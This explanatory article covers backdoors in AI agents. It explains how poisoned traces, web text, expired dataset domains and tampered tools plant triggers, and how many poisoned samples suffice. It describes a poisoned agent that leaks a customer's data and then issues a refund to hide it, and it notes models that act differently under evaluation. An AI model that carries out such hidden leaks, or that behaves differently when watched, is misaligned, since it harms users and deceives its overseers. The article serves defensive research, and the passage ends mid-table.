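# Why backdoor detection matters for AI agents: poisoned fine-tuning, third-party models and who bears the risk

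## What is a backdoor in an AI agent?

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a phrase, a hidden element on a web page, a date or a situation. Backdoors have become a more pressing problem because many language models now work as agents, which act over several steps using tools such as a browser, a shell or a company's software. A backdoor that would make a chatbot produce bad text can make an agent take a harmful action.

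Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle customer service. Training a language model from scratch costs too much, so the retailer starts with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and change. It buys a few thousand recordings of customer-service sessions from a data vendor, trains the model further on them, and deploys it as an agent with access to customer records. The agent works well for months. Then a harmless-looking sentence appears in one customer's record, and the agent sends her name, address and payment details to a server the retailer has never heard of before finishing the task she asked for.

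In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents much like this one in a simulated shop. In one of the poisoned recordings they print, a customer asks about the address on her account. The agent looks up her details, encounters the trigger in the text that comes back, and sends her data out. It then swaps a 1,000-piece jigsaw for a 500-piece one and refunds $7.98, so she would have had no reason to suspect anything.

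### The definition as a formula

Researchers write a backdoor as a conditional policy. A policy is the rule by which an agent gets from what is in front of it to its next action. With A for the attacker's policy and B for the ordinary one:

$$\pi_\theta(o)=\begin{cases}\pi_A(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\ \pi_B(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The observation $o$ is all the input the agent has at a given step: its instructions, the customer's messages and whatever its tools have returned. $\pi(o)$ is a probability distribution over the actions it could take next. $t\in o$ means that the trigger $t$ appears somewhere in the observation. $\pi_B$ is how an honestly trained agent would behave, and $\pi_A$ is how the attacker wants the agent to behave. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns.

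Boisvert and colleagues give essentially this formula for agents. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for finished models. Their paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, uses the same two branches for a model that only writes text, with the probability of an output in place of an action.

The same weights $\theta$ produce both branches of the formula. No line of code checks for $t$, so an engineer who reads all of the retailer's software will not find the "if". Testing can also miss the backdoor, because a test that doesn't include the trigger measures only $\pi_B$, which may be excellent.

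Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model they tried, a single token of the trigger (a word or piece of a word) did so roughly half the time. This helps the defender a little, since a search for the trigger can succeed without recovering it exactly.

### Where the idea comes from

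Research on attacks through training data goes back about twenty years. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, called them causative attacks, to distinguish them from attacks that only probe a finished system. Their running example was intrusion detection software, which learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. An adversary with some control over the traffic it learns from might teach it to let a particular break-in through. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, on an older type of classifier, uses the now-standard term, poisoning. It explains that poisoning is a practical concern because an attacker can often contribute new data to a training set, even though they can seldom access the existing data.

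Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, brought the trigger to modern neural networks. They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one, and who accepts it if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. They then trained three backdoored detectors of US road signs, each with a different sticker as its trigger. When the sticker was present, the detectors misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. A user who checked accuracy only on ordinary images would probably have accepted all three.

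Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored US sign detector to read Swedish signs, as a second user might. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a detector without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining. The backdoor partly survived, although the retraining replaced only the last layers of the network. In the original detectors, they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the image. This is encouraging for backdoor detection because the network contained evidence of the backdoor that accuracy on clean images did not reveal.

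Backdoors became a more serious problem with language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these models learn from web text, which strangers can write, and that the cost of training pushes developers to share and reuse models, so one compromised model can reach many users. Language models also increasingly call tools and handle sensitive data, so a backdoor can do more harm than making a detector misread a road sign. The retailer's agent, for example, can open a customer's file.

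### From upstream model to working agent

The supply chain of the retailer's agent has five stages, and the retailer fully controls perhaps two of them.

The retailer starts with an upstream model, one that someone else made and a developer builds on. It gets the model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets. The download is mostly weights, and nobody can tell from those numbers which data shaped them. Running a private copy has a security advantage, because customer data never goes to an outside model provider. Educated Guesswork (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, rates local models as somewhat safer for this sort of reason, but adds that they may still behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them.

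Next comes the data. Agents learn from traces, and a trace is a recorded sequence of what an agent observed and did:

$$(o_1,a_1),\,(o_2,a_2),\,\ldots,\,(o_T,a_T)$$

Each $o$ is an observation, each $a$ is the action that followed it, and $T$ is the number of steps. A short trace for the retailer might start with a complaint, followed by an order lookup, a refund and a reply. Developers can pay people to produce traces, buy them from vendors, take them from public collections, or have a stronger "teacher" model generate them. Boisvert and colleagues used a teacher model for their shop. One language model played the agent, another played the customer, and the researchers kept only the successful sessions, 4,000 samples in all. They report that developers increasingly generate traces this way because human demonstrations are expensive. A retailer that buys such traces usually can't see the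 web pages the teacher visited or the tools it used.

Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on this smaller dataset. At each step, it compares the model's output with the recorded action and shifts the weights to make that action more likely, which turns $\theta$ into a new set $\theta'$. The model learns to imitate whatever the traces contain. Data poisoning exploits this by placing harmful examples in the training data. If some traces pair a trigger with a leak, the agent learns to leak when the trigger appears, in the same way that it learns to issue refunds. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

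Packaging a model means bundling its weights with the code that runs them, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and configuration files. The packager often converts or compresses the weights first so that they run on cheaper hardware. The packager may not be the one who trained the model.

Finally, at deployment, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the retailer) connects the tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "look up this customer" or "send this message". Without tools, the model only produces text. The deployer also decides what each tool is allowed to do, and a backdoor can use only the tools the agent has.

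In this chain, the retailer runs the fine-tuning and the deployment itself. An attacker doesn't need access to either, because publishing the upstream model or selling some of the traces can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Four measures

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and by the task success rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. They measure a detector by its detection rate and false positive rate. The detection rate, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned models, samples or actions that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

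Suppose the retailer hires testers who know the trigger. They send the agent 1,000 requests, 100 of which contain it. The agent leaks data in 90 of those 100 and never leaks otherwise, so the attack success rate is 90%. It completes 850 of the 1,000 requests correctly, so the task success rate is 85%. A guardrail model, which is a separate model that flags text or actions that look harmful, checks the record of every request. It flags 72 of the 90 leaks, a detection rate of 80%. It also flags 91 of the 910 requests without a leak, a false positive rate of 10%.

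An agent can leak data and still finish its job, so attack success and task success can both be high. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both are high. They count an attack as successful only if the agent uses the malicious action with the attacker's own address, so that the data would arrive there.

The detector performed respectably in a test where leaks were common, but most of its alarms would be false where leaks are rare. At the same detection and false positive rates, if ten of 10,000 real requests were leaks, the guardrail model would flag eight of them along with 999 harmless requests. The retailer's staff would have to check 1,007 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred of them real. A detection rate quoted without a false positive rate is therefore close to useless for judging a detector.

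### Prompt injection, malware and hidden aims

A backdoor is different from a prompt injection, though people often confuse them. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It works even on honestly trained models, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably separate them. Deleting the planted text ends the attack. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model contains it, and its trigger need not look like an instruction. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, puts supply chain attacks and prompt injection in separate categories, according to the OECD's summary.

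One attack can combine prompt injection with a backdoor. In an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, a teacher model encountered planted instructions while recording traces and followed them. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller student model on those traces, and the same planted text served as the trigger at deployment. To check whether this was simply prompt injection, they also tested the text on the student before fine-tuning. It followed the instructions in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and in 41% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces, the figures were 100% and 91.65%.

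Training clearly made a large difference, but it is harder to say how much of that came from the poison, at least for WebArena, where fine-tuning also raised the student's task success from 0.6% to about 16%. An agent that gets better at using its tools probably also gets better at carrying out a planted instruction. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would be a fairer comparison.

Malware in a model file is a different problem. Microsoft notes in its announcement of the scanner research that an attacker can tamper with either a language model's weights or the code that turns them into output. Malicious code in a model file can run on the retailer's machine as soon as someone loads the model. Such files have turned up on public model hubs, and ordinary malware scanning is the first line of defence against them. A learned backdoor contains no malicious code for that kind of scan to find,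 so the retailer can get a clean result and still have a model that leaks.

The hardest case to distinguish from a backdoor is a model that hides aims it acquired without any attacker. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of AI risks, reports that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. The formula fits this behaviour if $t$ is "this does not look like a test". Microsoft also allows that benign failures, not just malicious ones, could produce backdoor-like behaviour. Researchers use planted backdoors as stand-ins for models with hidden aims. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) did this to test whether safety training removes the backdoors.

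A backdoor in the usual sense comes from poisoned examples, and normally someone chose the trigger and can set it off at will. A model that developed its aims in ordinary training has no poisoned examples or attacker behind it, and this affects which detectors could work on it. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner starts by getting a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, but a model trained on unpoisoned data has none to reproduce.

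## How does poisoned data get into an agent's training set?

Most research on data poisoning assumes the poison is already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how it gets there. Hundreds of earlier papers had covered what poisoned data does, how to hide it and how to defend against it, but hardly any had looked at whether an attacker could put it there.

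Different people could tamper with each kind of data the retailer's agent learned from. In pretraining, the long first stage, someone else trained the upstream model on a huge collection of web text. The agent then learned from traces, and perhaps from people's ratings of its answers.

### Public web text

To poison web text, an attacker has to control some words on pages that a crawler will copy. They don't need to know who will train on the copy or what the resulting model will do, but they also can't choose their victim.

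Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and many developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a randomly timed edit will rarely reach a training set. But the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. An edit that is live at that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later reverts it. Using 18 months of edit histories, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below these figures.

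Wikipedia is a tiny part of what models read, though. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and split the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data into three parts:

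$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{captured})$$

Strangers can get text into a training set by adding it to a public web page, for example in a comment. Graf and colleagues looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When the pages were converted to plain text, 71.9% of the comments survived. Only 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates suggests that about 0.13% of pages could carry a stranger's comment into a training set.

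That is a small chance per page, but an attacker may not need many poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) backdoored models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to target about 186,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is not much for automated spam.

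The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. It counts every page with comments as open to strangers, and it starts from pages that the crawler is already known to have visited. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites and simulated the rest, so the estimate doesn't subtract many of the comments that moderators and spam filters would block. They also ran the same analysis on adverts and found that these don't work at all, because an advert's text never reaches the plain-text copy of the page.

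Getting text into the training set also doesn't guarantee that it changes the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included text favouring one of two rival companies. When this poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the difference fell to 2.6 points. However, the poison had no trigger, and a backdoor might last longer than a general preference.

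Some website owners who object to AI already use tools that feed crawlers nonsense, or text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports finding 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a training set that developers can download. The researchers also ran code files from one of the tools through a public filtering procedure, which accepted 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, although two thirds of the code samples that the researchers checked by hand contained errors.

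This material has no trigger, so it can't plant a backdoor. But it shows that deliberately bad text from strangers gets into training data, and that the filters check whether a document looks normal, not whether it is correct. A poisoned document that looks normal would probably pass too. The case for this route is weak on what happens next, because none of these studies trained an agent to see whether web text alone could teach it to misuse a tool.

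### Shared datasets

Many datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the contents. The pages can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different content to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues found that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains for $60. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains from each of ten such datasets and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. An attacker who buys the domains doesn't need to know who will download the data or when.

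They also tested whether so little poison would affect a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified their target image in 60% of cases. This showed that a few bad files can affect a model trained on a large dataset, although this was an image model and the attack caused a specific mistake rather than a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

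Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset of about three million images, they found a single domain whose new owner was serving different pictures, and these were adverts. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only two datasets and one method of attack.

The defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets have since added hashes. But harmless changes also make a file fail the check. Of the 2.9 million images still online in the smaller dataset, only 1.1 million were identical to the originals.

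Hashes help less with traces. They prove that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer published it, so they protect users only if the maintainer and the contributors were honest. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a company blog post about *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin suggest that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. If the retailer downloaded that dataset, every hash would match. The attacker would need an account, and the maintainers would have to accept the contribution. How often they would do so depends on how they review contributions, which the blog post doesn't measure.

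### Data vendors and contractors

A retailer that buys traces relies on people it doesn't know. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, though how feasible this is in practice has been studied less than the poisoning of web text. Yet Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that the literature most commonly assumes an attacker has this access and can insert samples into the fine-tuning data.

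Boisvert and colleagues make that assumption too, and they show in detail what follows from it for agents. Their team, mostly from the software company ServiceNow and the Montreal AI institute Mila, first released *Malice in Agentland* in October 2025 and has since revised it. They set out three threat models, which are descriptions of what an attacker controls and wants:

- In direct data poisoning, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies traces that pair a trigger with a harmful action.
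- With a backdoored upstream model, the attacker publishes a model for others to build on.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker tampers with a website or tool that a teacher agent uses while it records traces.

The researchers ran all three on the customer-service tasks of τ-Bench and the web-browsing tasks of WebArena. The retail part of τ-Bench, which simulates a shop, has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks. They also used a smaller set of τ-Bench airline tasks and a 165-task version of WebArena. They repeated each τ-Bench experiment three times and each WebArena experiment twice. Most of the agents they trained were small open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

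An attacker who sells traces must control a small share of the data and know what the agent's input looks like and which actions it can take. If a trace contains an action that the agent's software doesn't accept, the agent learns only to produce errors. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's weights, the rest of the training data or the training schedule. The actions are probably easy to find out, since agent frameworks publish their standard ones, but the attacker can use only those the software accepts. Boisvert and colleagues had to add an action for calling outside services to their web agent, which it used to leak data.

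With 5% of the retail traces poisoned, an agent with 7 billion parameters leaked data in 99.7% of triggered tasks. It completed 35.4% of its tasks, compared with 22.6% for the same model before fine-tuning, so a buyer who made only that comparison would see an improvement. An agent trained on clean traces completed 41.7%. A buyer who had one might suspect a problem, although the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

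The researchers put the poisoned traces in the dataset themselves, so the experiment measures only what happens after that. It doesn't measure how hard it would be to get hired by a vendor or to get bad traces past the vendor's checks. The route looks plausible because an insider doesn't need to break into anything, but there is less evidence for it than for poisoning through web text, where researchers have at least measured the steps.

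### Human feedback

Developers also train models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A dishonest rater could reward harmful answers to requests that contain a trigger. The rater would need to control some of the ratings and have some influence over the requests, but wouldn't need access to the model's weights.

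Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work by Rando and Tramèr as an example of a backdoor planted this way. They describe a similar attack in which a trigger phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have also published the poisoned data for such a backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues tested data filters on 2,000 pairs of poisoned and clean examples from it.

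The attack has been demonstrated in the laboratory, but how practical it is depends on things neither paper measures, such as how many people rate each answer and whether the developer excludes raters who disagree with everyone else. It also matters less for some agents than for chatbots, because there are no raters to corrupt when the training reward depends only on a program's check of whether the agent finished its task.

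### Traces from a teacher agent

The retailer could avoid vendors by having a stronger teacher agent record the traces. This removes the risk of a dishonest contractor, but the teacher still reads whatever its tools and websites return. In environment poisoning, an attacker plants an instruction in that content. If the teacher follows it, the student model trained on the traces learns to do the same.

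The attacker has to control a page or tool that the teacher will use, and the text planted there has to fool the teacher. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or to persuade anyone to buy or download anything, because the retailer collects the poisoned data itself.

Boisvert and colleagues tried this on both benchmarks. On τ-Bench, they tampered with a tool that looked like an ordinary part of the shop's record-keeping. The tool returned text with an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. The teacher did so in 200 of the 4,000 training samples (5%). They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the whole set.

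The WebArena version is more interesting because the traces had to pass two filters. The researchers used an existing method to collect traces without human supervision. Hundreds of agents, each with a different personality, explored websites for up to 40 steps. After every four steps, another model wrote a goal that would explain what the agent had done. A third model judged whether the trace made sense as an attempt at that goal, and the method kept only high-scoring traces. All three roles used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

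The researchers planted the instruction on pages that the explorers visited. After both filters, 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 training samples (2.3%) contained the harmful action. The filters were meant to remove aimless or incoherent browsing, and an agent that follows an instruction on a page can look coherent. Specialised guardrail models did somewhat better on the web data, but the best of the four tested still missed about three in ten of the poisoned samples.

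Both students then followed the same planted text in more than 90% of new tasks. Fine-tuning also nearly doubled task success on τ-Bench, to 43.8%. The agent trained on clean traces in the direct-poisoning experiment did about as well, so the retailer would have had no warning from the student's task scores.

The WebArena student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, still completed only about one task in six, so it wasn't ready for deployment, and a much better agent might respond differently. The researchers also chose which pages and tools to tamper with, so the teacher was bound to encounter the planted text. A real attacker would have to get it onto pages that trace-collecting agents visit. The prices that Carlini and colleagues found for expired domains suggest that owning such pages can be cheap. But their logs recorded dataset downloads, and how often a teacher agent would visit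 such a page is still unknown.

### Is environment poisoning only prompt injection?

A sceptic could say that this is just a more complicated form of prompt injection, because the teacher and the student both obeyed the same planted text, and everybody already knew that language models do this.

Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that training makes a temporary injection persistent. Once the teacher's mistake is in the traces, the student and any other model trained on them learn it as correct behaviour. As evidence, they note that the planted text worked much less often before fine-tuning, although on WebArena part of that difference may arise because fine-tuning also taught the student to use a browser.

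The behaviour that persists in the student model is also narrower than the threat model suggests. In that threat model, Boisvert and colleagues separate the trigger, which can look harmless, from the instruction that makes the teacher model misbehave. In the experiment, the planted instruction served as both, so the attacker has to get the full instruction in front of the student again at deployment, where defenders have another chance to filter it out as a prompt injection. In their direct-poisoning experiments, a harmless-looking trigger was enough. If environment poisoning could produce a student that responds to such a trigger without the instruction, the sceptic's objection would fail. From this experiment, the researchers conclude only that an attacker can use environment poisoning to make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection.

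## How much poisoned data is enough?

An attacker needs enough poisoned data to change the model, and researchers have usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work on backdoors mostly used rates of 5% or less because researchers reasoned that an outsider can influence only a small part of someone else's data. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yiming Zhang and others that assumed 0.1%.

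This assumption made larger models look safer, and attacks on the largest ones look impractical, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use 20 training tokens per parameter. That gives a model with 600 million parameters 12 billion tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters 260 billion. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data and each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, they need about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one.

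However, larger models also learn more from each example, which could make up for the poison being more diluted. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work at every model size.

### 250 documents

A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount as well. For each of these eight combinations, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

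The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

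With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents are a minute share of the data:

$$250\times 1{,}680=420{,}000\ \text{tokens},\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

That is about 600 times less than the 0.1% in the older work. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times larger, but the backdoor worked no better there. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the larger models had processed far more clean text by then.

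A second experiment varied the share of poisoned data directly. The researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures with between 0.1% and 5% poison. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Attack success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

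Souly and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Training updates the weights once per batch of examples, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than 50 spread over 50 batches. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model did need more of them in total. If poison is rare, nearly every poisoned document lands in its own batch, so the number of poisoned documents is roughly the number of updates that include poison, however much clean text lies between them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the clean batches in between fail to undo the effect, since long training on clean data does weaken these backdoors.

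### The same question in fine-tuning

An attacker who sells traces to the retailer would be poisoning its fine-tuning data, where the datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned samples the attack needed barely changed. They summarised the results in a fitted formula:

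$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the dataset. As $\beta$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks towards zero, so dataset size matters less and attack success approaches 86%. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned samples to reach 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%.

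The formula is more useful for showing the trend than for predicting a number. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Their equivalent formula for GPT-3.5-turbo puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 samples, but in the language-switching runs it describes, the model passed that mark only between 50 and 90 samples.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, on both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. Adding clean data again made little difference for either one. For the language switch, 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. But the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, made a large difference. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of samples needed from 90 to 20. So the "near-constant number" in their paper's title is constant only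 as the dataset grows with other settings fixed, and a different training recipe can change it several times over.

### Poisoned traces for agents

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues tested agents. They added different amounts of poisoned data to the traces for their simulated shop and for web browsing. In the shop, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1.02%, and 100, or 2.5% of the data, produced a rate of 97.13%.

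This sharp threshold matters for data filtering. Removing 20 of 100 poisoned samples would almost eliminate the backdoor, but if the attacker had supplied 200, the agent would probably still leak data nearly every time after the same 20 were removed. A filter that catches a fixed fraction of the poisoned samples helps only if the attacker supplied few beyond the threshold.

On the web tasks, 225 samples (0.5%) were the fewest with any effect, and 454 (1%) gave 99.1%. The web agent needed more poisoned samples than the shop agent, but a smaller share. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether count or share matters. For example, the shop agent trained on its data up to five times and the web agent up to twice, so training could have used 100 poisoned shop samples 500 times in total and 225 web samples 450 times. Within each experiment, the researchers also kept the clean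 data fixed, so the count and the share rose together.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to work through a command line. The backdoor made the agent add a hidden tool call that leaked the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they separately varied the number of poisoned examples, from 25 to 3,181, and the number of clean ones, from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if attack success reached 90%.

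No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned data. This is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters for agents too, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

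Near the threshold, the attack's success depended largely on chance. In one setting, four runs with different random seeds ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training loss, the error developers usually watch during training, was almost identical. A developer who watched only the loss would have had no warning, and an attacker with about 1,000 examples couldn't have been sure the attack would work.

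The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 agents with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Clean examples teach the agent when not to misbehave, so an attacker who supplies too much poison produces an agent that also misbehaves without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to notice. The poisoned percentage may also remain useful for predicting general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites recent work that includes it in formulas for how a model's performance improves with scale.

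*SilentCall* needed about ten times as many poisoned examples as the simulated shop, and the reason is unclear. It may be that Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, called a LoRA adapter, while Boisvert and colleagues updated all the weights. A date may also be harder to learn as a trigger than a passage of text. Either way, the retailer's vendor would need to slip in somewhere between a hundred and a thousand bad traces, which a vendor supplying several thousand could easily do.

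### Some triggers and actions take more poison

On the web tasks, Boisvert and colleagues compared triggers that read like ordinary website prose with triggers that were random-looking strings of identifiers. With 5% of the data poisoned and triggers 100 tokens long, the prose trigger worked in 98.2% of tasks and the random one in 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%, which a buyer might well notice. For a random trigger of 500 tokens, the same increase in poisoned data raised attack success from 0.6% to 67.9%.

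This is bad for defenders, because a random string is the easiest kind of trigger for a person or a filter to spot. But random triggers don't always need so much poison. Souly and colleagues also used an artificial trigger, and 250 documents were enough, perhaps because producing gibberish is much simpler to learn than making a tool call with the right address and data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack that uses the length of the input as its trigger and needs no special wording. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack reached an average success rate of 91.43%.

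How well poisoning works also depends on the malicious action. When Boisvert and colleagues changed the action from leaking data to visiting the attacker's website, poisoning 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 69%. The agent completed only 5% of its tasks because leaving the site interrupted its work. A leak takes one extra step and lets the agent carry on, so it is easier to teach and harder to notice.

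### From poisoned web text to an agent's command

Poisoned traces show an agent exactly what to do. Models train on web text much earlier, before they learn to use tools, so there was some reason to hope that a few hundred poisoned web pages couldn't make an agent misuse its tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

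With 0.1% of the web text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine. It did so for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. The style of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much. With documents in a different style but the same share of poison, the rates fell to 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string.

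These figures are higher than ordinary attack success rates would be, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If an agent misbehaved in 2% of its runs on a prompt, that prompt would have a 48% chance of counting as a success. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a trigger that occurs naturally and often, but the single-run success rate matters more when the attacker has to plant the trigger each time.

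Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, using the rare trigger and a single training run at each level. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be partly because a command is harder to learn than gibberish. The command also had to survive all the training that turns a model into an agent, while Souly and colleagues measured their main result before any such training. Hu and colleagues didn't try so few documents with the stronger trigger, so 2,500 might work more often with that trigger.

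At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need about 500,000 documents. If website comments reach training sets at the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, this would take more than 12 million comments, compared with about 6,300 for 250 documents. At least with the methods published so far, an attack therefore has to be much larger to produce a reliable command than to produce gibberish.

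### Do larger models need less poison?

Boisvert and colleagues trained four sizes of the same model family on the shop data, with 200 poisoned samples (5%) each time:

| Parameters | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
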